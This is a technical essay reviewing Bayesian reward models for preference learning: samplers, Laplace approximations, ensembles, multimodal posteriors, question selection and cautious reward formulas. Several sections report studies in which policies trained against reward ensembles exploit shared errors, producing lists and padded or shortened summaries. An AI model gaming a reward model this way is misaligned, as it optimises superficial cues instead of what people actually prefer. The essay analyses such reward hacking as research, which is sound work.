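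The MCMC baseline's 780 minutes looks surprisingly long for a layer with 64 inputs. The baseline ran the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS) for 1,000 iterations at the start and 520 after each answer, or about 32,000 in total. Bayesian REX took three times as many steps, also with 64 features, in five minutes on a laptop. The two times aren't directly comparable, because NUTS does much more work per iteration and the 780 minutes may include retraining the frozen layers. Still, I expect that a version that stored the feature sums would close much of the gap.

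The prior for the MCMC baseline matters, but Zhou and Biyik don't state it. With 64 weights and 68 answers, some setting of the last layer will usually fit every answer, including the mistaken ones. Scaling up those weights keeps raising the likelihood, so the posterior has a peak only because of the prior. A Gaussian prior would guarantee exactly one peak.

There is less evidence on calibration. On a single walking task with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error. The ensemble had the lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), and PreferenceEKF had the second lowest. Plots pooled over all the tasks suggest that PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated.

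Despite these differences, robot policies trained on each method's reward model performed similarly, about as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Zhou and Biyik note that other researchers have also found only a loose connection between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how well the resulting policy performs.

The posteriors in the two leading methods each had a single peak, one because of how the last layer works and the other by assumption. The tie between the methods therefore doesn't show what a posterior over the whole network would add. It also doesn't show how much the Gaussian assumption worsened the results, because the methods sampled different parameters as well. Running MCMC in the filter's 200 directions would have separated the effect of the Gaussian from the effect of the choice of parameters. Zhou and Biyik mention that earlier researchers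 used a form of MCMC in such subspaces.

### Several annotators are not several peaks

Zhou and Biyik designed their single-peaked filter for one annotator, but they also tested all five methods on answers from a crowd of real people. No method predicted these answers well, and none predicted them better when it chose its questions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd's preferences were probably multimodal and that the methods could not capture this.

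This is a conjecture about disagreement between people. Even a perfect sampler would fail in the same way if the reward model allowed only one reward function for everybody, as in the example of the thousand people who split evenly between two shelves. The natural remedy is a mixture of reward functions, like the one Myers and colleagues fitted to rankings.

Zhou and Biyik propose particle filters, which represent the posterior as a set of weighted parameter settings. A particle filter could track several peaks in the posterior for one person. For a group of people who disagree, it would help only if the reward model could also represent several reward functions.

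The crowd test's result may have causes other than disagreement between annotators. Real people may judge video clips by something other than the simulator's reward, or make mistakes that don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting each annotator separately would help to distinguish these explanations. If those fits were good, disagreement would be the likely cause.

### Reward models built on language models

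Work on language models still often uses the last layer, but usually with a Laplace approximation instead of MCMC. *RewardUQ* compares four methods, none of which uses MCMC: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the language model's own weights), dropout, and a single linear layer with a Gaussian prior and a Laplace approximation.

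The comparison tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 62,000 preferences, then repeated the training on two other collections of 77,000 and 273,000. It measured performance on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The underlying models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the adapters and dropout were tested only on models of up to 4 billion. Some of the underlying models were general language models, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preferences.

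To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives each answer's score an interval and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score is

C_right / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is the accuracy, and C_right and C_wrong are the shares of all comparisons that the model gets right and wrong with confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and is confident about half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones. Its score is 0.42. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about everything gets 0.40. So the score gives surprisingly little credit for knowing when to hesitate, though the comparison did screen out badly calibrated settings before ranking them.

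The overlap rule also does not account for the correlation between two scores. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and the gap is 1.5. Intervals one standard deviation wide on each side overlap, so the rule counts the prediction as unconfident. But the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the model assigns a high probability to the higher-scoring answer being better.

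The linear layer ranked highest in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, and *RewardUQ* does not name an overall winner. Methods that froze the language model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which could change the features. This fits the coffee example, since a posterior over the last layer is limited by the quality of the features below it.

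The winning Gaussian is cruder than a true Laplace approximation. In the exact formula, a comparison adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of its outcome. This factor is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0.05 when one is predicted with 95% confidence. *RewardUQ* sets the factor to 1 for every comparison to save computation, as earlier work did. Scaling the intervals afterwards can correct their overall width, but not the relative weight of easy and hard comparisons.

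Even so, MCMC over the same linear layer would probably not have changed the rankings much. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has one peak, and tens of thousands of comparisons should make it nearly Gaussian in the directions they constrain.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* uses a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose questions. Its reward model is based on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Training adjusts about 6 million of them, but the approximation gives a distribution only to those in the last layer, about 512. One reason the paper gives is that the matrix of second derivatives for a whole network may be indefinite, meaning that the log posterior curves upwards in some directions. This can't happen in the last layer, where the log posterior is concave and so has only one peak.

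For each prompt, the method draws a sample from the posterior, picks the highest-scoring answer under that sample, and then chooses a rival. A setting α determines whether this choice favors the rival whose comparison is most uncertain (α = 0) or a strong rival (α = 1). Another reward model replaced the human annotator.

With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The random baseline did worse with more data, which suggests that runs vary quite a lot. In the larger experiment, the best setting was α = 1, which ignores the uncertainty when choosing the rival answer, while α = 0 reached only 58.7%. The posterior still influenced the choice of the first answer, but the experiment is weak evidence that the posterior's width was useful.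 The paper calls the uncertainty estimates calibrated but measures only accuracy.

### Beyond the last layer

Low-rank adapters are an obvious next step because they are much smaller than the language model but can still change its features. *RewardUQ* notes that Yang and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to adapters in 2024, and several groups have trained ensembles of adapters.

Sampling adapters would bring back the many-peak problem. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that the training adjusts. In the simplest case, B is a single column and A a single row. Changing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so every peak away from zero has a mirror image, as with v and w in the one-unit network. These mirror images are harmless because they give the same predictions, but the adapter also changes the features, so the posterior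 could have other peaks that give different predictions.

The computation needed for sampling is a weaker objection than it was. Sommer and Rügamer report sampling 218 million parameters of a fine-tuned Llama 3, and a reward model can use the same network with a different final layer. Scoring every answer with many sampled networks would still take a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their subspace method would work for reward models of that size.

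Computation is even less of an obstacle for small reward models. Zhou and Biyik's networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and Neal sampled a network with 17,457 parameters in ten hours on one graphics card. Repeating such a run after each of 60 answers would take weeks, but a single run after the last answer would take less time than Zhou and Biyik's last-layer baseline did.

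## When does a missed peak change a decision?

A reward model's weights affect a decision only through the scores they produce, so missing a peak doesn't change the decision if that peak is a copy of one the sampler has already visited.

Missing a peak can also be harmless when it represents a different function. The one-unit network could explain the answers of the woman who dislikes lukewarm coffee with either a rising reward or a falling one. The table gives the scores under each reward, relative to lukewarm coffee, using the round settings from earlier. It also includes a cup of tea, whose score we assume is known to be 1.2.

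| Drink | Rising reward | Falling reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | 1.93 | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| Iced coffee | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.95 |
| Tea | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Suppose a machine makes only coffee and the sampler finds only the rising reward. Hot coffee then has the highest expected reward. Averaged over both peaks, hot and iced coffee are equally good, so the sampler's estimate is far too confident but leads to no worse a choice. If the machine also makes tea, the rising reward still favours hot coffee, but tea has the highest average over both peaks, so missing a peak changes the decision. Hot coffee would have the highest average if the falling reward held less than 37% of the probability.

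### Choosing the next question

As a formula, the expected information gain of a question is

gain = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p_m is the probability of one of the two answers under posterior sample m, and the subtracted term is the uncertainty due to her own inconsistency. The estimate that Zhou and Biyik use approaches the exact gain as the number of samples grows, provided the samples come from the posterior.

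The rising reward gives a probability of 0.88 that she prefers hot coffee to iced, and the falling one gives 0.12. The average is 0.5, so her answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Of this, 0.54 bits come from her inconsistency, and the other 0.46 are the expected information gain from asking her. If all the samples are exactly at the rising reward, the estimated gain is zero. It rises to about 0.03 bits if the output weight v varies as much as her answers allow.

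The stuck sampler also gives an expected information gain of about 0.03 bits for asking her about hot and lukewarm coffee a twenty-first time, so its estimates don't favor the question that would settle the matter. Ensembles are often used with a simpler rule, which picks the question on which the members' predictions vary most. That rule fails in the same way if all the members are at one peak.

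This mistake can perpetuate itself. Suppose she actually prefers iced coffee. Five answers saying so would lower the ratio of the density at the rising peak to the density at the pass from 2,700 to about 5, and the chain could then escape easily. But a learner that uses the chain's samples to choose questions is unlikely to ask the one that would reveal this preference, whereas a learner that chooses questions at random will eventually ask it.

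That may be one reason why random questions are hard to beat. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing questions with an ensemble of language reward models did no better than choosing at random. PreferenceEKF also barely gained from choosing its questions. Both results could have other explanations, such as most questions in the pool being informative.

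### Acting cautiously

Training a language model against a reward model usually means maximising

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is the price of drifting away from it. The best π multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.2, one extra point of reward makes an answer 148 times as likely relative to the others.

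Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single score should stand in for r when r is uncertain. Averaging the multiplier over the posterior gives an optimistic effective reward:

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The exponential grows so quickly that the highest plausible rewards dominate the average, so uncertainty raises an answer's score. The pessimistic version is its mirror image:

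r_pess = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Now the lowest rewards dominate, and uncertainty lowers the score. Hahami and colleagues derive this formula by imagining an adversary who replaces the posterior p with another distribution Q, chosen to minimize the average reward plus a penalty of β KL(Q ‖ p). The adversary's best choice is to reweight each reward r by exp(−r/β). As β grows, both formulas approach the ordinary average. As β falls to zero, the pessimistic one approaches the lowest reward that has any probability.

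For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the two values are exactly μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The second applies the familiar penalty on disagreement, with its strength set by β instead of by tuning. The strength still involves a choice, because the adversary's β and the training β are different quantities that Hahami and colleagues equate for simplicity. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

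Suppose an answer's reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The table compares its pessimistic value with that of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and with the value from a sampler stuck at the +1 peak.

| β | Both peaks | Gaussian | Stuck at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.86 | −2.50 | 1 |

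At β = 0.2, the Gaussian value is far below −1, the worst possible reward. A system that used it would choose an answer certain to score −2 over this one. Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a suspect answer a high reward and two give it a low one.

With the stuck sampler, the system makes the opposite mistake and ranks the gamble above a certain reward of 0.9. A sampler stuck at −1 would give a value much closer to the correct −0.86. Missing a peak therefore harms a cautious system's decisions mainly when the outcome is bad at that peak, and an optimistic system's when it is good.

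Strong caution also makes the exact weight of a bad peak less important. At β = 0.2, the pessimistic value is −0.86 if the bad peak holds half the probability, −0.54 if it holds 10%, and −0.08 if it holds only 1%. Even the 1% peak makes a guaranteed reward of 0 look better, although it lowers the ordinary average by just 0.02. An ensemble that gives its peaks the wrong weights could therefore still support cautious decisions, as long as it includes the bad peaks.

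Finding the peaks takes enough samples as well as good mixing. Five independent draws from the exact posterior will miss a peak that holds 10% of the probability 59% of the time. Hahami and colleagues note that the pessimistic formula comes out too high on average when computed from a finite sample. For small ensembles they recommend the Gaussian version, even though a variance estimated from five members typically has a relative error of about 71%. That advice looks doubtful for a posterior with separate peaks and a small β.

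They also take the practical success of variance penalties as a sign that real ensembles are fairly symmetric and have one peak. But an ensemble would look like that whenever all its members landed at the same peak, whatever the shape of the posterior.

Assuming a Gaussian makes some planning problems much easier. One cautious goal is to find the policy that guarantees the highest return with, say, 95% posterior probability. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that Delage and Mannor proved this is NP-hard for general reward distributions, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They also report Delage and Mannor's proof that standard solvers can handle the problem when the rewards are Gaussian. Chen and Bowling allow general distributions by changing the goal. They draw N models from the posterior, pick the k under which the policy does worst, and maximise the average return over those k.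 For uncertain rewards, this has an efficient approximate solution whatever the posterior's shape. The method needs only samples, but it can't protect against a reward function that the sampler never draws.

### Averaging across peaks

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue against using the posterior mean with an example of five states in a row, whose true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The expert always uses the first action. The learner sees her choice in every state, knows that the three middle rewards are zero, and has a prior centred on the true values of the other two. The best policy for the posterior mean still stays in the first state, contrary to the expert's choice, while the best policy for the posterior's highest point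 matches her choice in every state.

This failure can occur with a single peak. The rewards that make a complete policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such rewards satisfies them too. The posterior mean falls outside the set of such rewards because the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior gives some weight to rewards under which the expert chose badly.

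If the learner sees only part of the behaviour, separate peaks can cause the same problem by themselves. Suppose a woman walks past a café and down a street that leads to a library and a park, and nobody sees which one she enters. The café is worth 0.6 at both peaks. At one peak the library is worth 1 and the park 0, and at the other the values are reversed. Both peaks explain why she passed the café. But under the mean reward the library and the park are worth 0.5 each, so she should have stopped at the café.

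Whether this is a mistake depends on how the mean is used. If a robot has to book one destination for her in advance, the café is the best choice, with an average of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The return of any fixed plan is linear in the rewards, so the best plan for the mean reward also has the best average return over the posterior. She can do better only because she knows which place she likes.

To predict what she will do, one should average the predictions from each peak rather than the rewards. With α = 5 in the Boltzmann formula, each peak gives a probability of 0.88 that she walks past the café, so the average is also 0.88. Using the mean reward gives a probability of 0.38.

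Averaging returns also requires the sampled reward functions to share a scale. Each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect which answer has the highest average, but it makes the minimum or median across models meaningless, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. They therefore train with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

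The size of the gaps is a harder problem. A gap of 10 and a gap of 20 both mean that she practically always makes the same choice, so only the prior distinguishes them. Yet if we average the raw scores, a peak with 10% of the probability and a gap of 20 outweighs one with 90% and a gap of 2 in the other direction, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9 × 2. Rescaling every sampled function so that the best available option scores 1 and the worst scores 0 would reverse the decision. Neither method is obviously right, because averaging raw scores treats consistent choices as evidence of strong preferences, while rescaling discards any information about their strength.

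Choi and Kim compared policies from the posterior's highest point and from its mean on square boards with 576 or 1,024 states. With a Gaussian prior that matched the true one, the policy from the highest point lost less value in all four settings where they ran both. It lost 0.16 in the smallest setting, compared with 2.21 for the policy from the mean, and 0.77 in the largest, compared with 0.90. With a uniform prior, the highest point did better in three settings and worse in one.

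These results are weaker evidence against the posterior mean than they appear. Because of the linearity above, no method can beat the exact posterior mean on average value if the prior and the likelihood are both correct. The gap must therefore have another cause, such as a chain that had not converged, chance variation among the ten sets of demonstrations, or a likelihood that modeled mistakes when the expert made none.

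### When all the reward models make the same mistake

Covering several peaks helps only if the reward functions at those peaks make different errors. Most of the evidence comes from ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on each task to get 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

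Ensembles of five reward models benefited from these differences. For the largest models, the summaries picked by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Gleave and Irving had suspected that a shared pretrained model explained their own negative results, and the gap between the two ensembles supports that explanation.

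The ensemble's members all shared some errors, even though they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models encouraged the same habits, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the problem.

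Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The posterior may contain plausible reward functions that penalize long lists but that the five training runs missed. Alternatively, the architecture, the prior and the data may make such functions implausible, in which case even a perfect sampler would rarely draw them. The ensemble results don't show which explanation is right, and better sampling would help only in the first case.

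*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose m members each see a true difference of 1 plus noise with variance s², and any two members' noise has correlation η. The accuracy of their combined judgement is

Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With s² = 4, one member is right 69% of the time. Five independent members are right 87% of the time, and the accuracy approaches 100% as more join. If η is 0.5, five members reach only 74%, and no number of them can exceed 76%.

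Some ensembles that take little compute to train are likely to have highly correlated errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models that share one language model, and each trains only a final layer of 2,048 parameters. If ten such layers were trained to convergence on the same answers with a penalty on squared weights, they would be identical, so any disagreement would reflect where training started and stopped more than the width of the posterior.

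Another approach is to change the model so that the shared error becomes less plausible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each score from non-negative factors, with a prior that keeps most of them close to zero, to reduce the model's reliance on superficial cues such as length. The paper approximates the posterior with single-peaked Weibull distributions and reports substantially less exploitation of the reward model. If that result holds up, the prior may matter more for shared errors than how many peaks the approximation covers.

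### A perfect sample from the wrong posterior

Even a sampler that draws exactly from the posterior can produce a bad reward model. Suppose an annotator doesn't care about length, but one time in five she is tired and clicks on the longer answer without reading. When two answers are equally good, she will choose the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this only as a score gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. With a flat prior, the posterior for the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 after 100 such comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000, at which point the true gap of zero is about 20 standard deviations from the posterior mean.

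There is only one peak, so all the chains will agree, and R-hat will be close to 1. The pessimistic penalty won't help either, because it is just 0.001 at β = 0.2. A language model trained with that β would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 7.6.

A wrong prior can do similar damage. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write that the need for a correct prior is an often-mentioned limitation of Bayesian methods. They point to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which measure how consistent a prior is with the data and can help in deciding whether to trust the posterior or a plain empirical estimate. Work on these bounds was mostly theoretical when they wrote in 2015.

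Adding an unknown rate of tired clicks repairs the likelihood in this example, but the 60% could then come from a liking for length, a habit of clicking without reading, or any mixture of the two. More comparisons between equally good answers can't distinguish these explanations, so the posterior has a ridge, and a prior that favours simple explanations could split it into two peaks. A more accurate likelihood can therefore make the posterior harder to sample. Showing her a long answer that is plainly terrible could distinguish the explanations, because a slight liking for length would hardly ever lead her to choose it, while tired clicks would lead her to choose it a fifth of the time.
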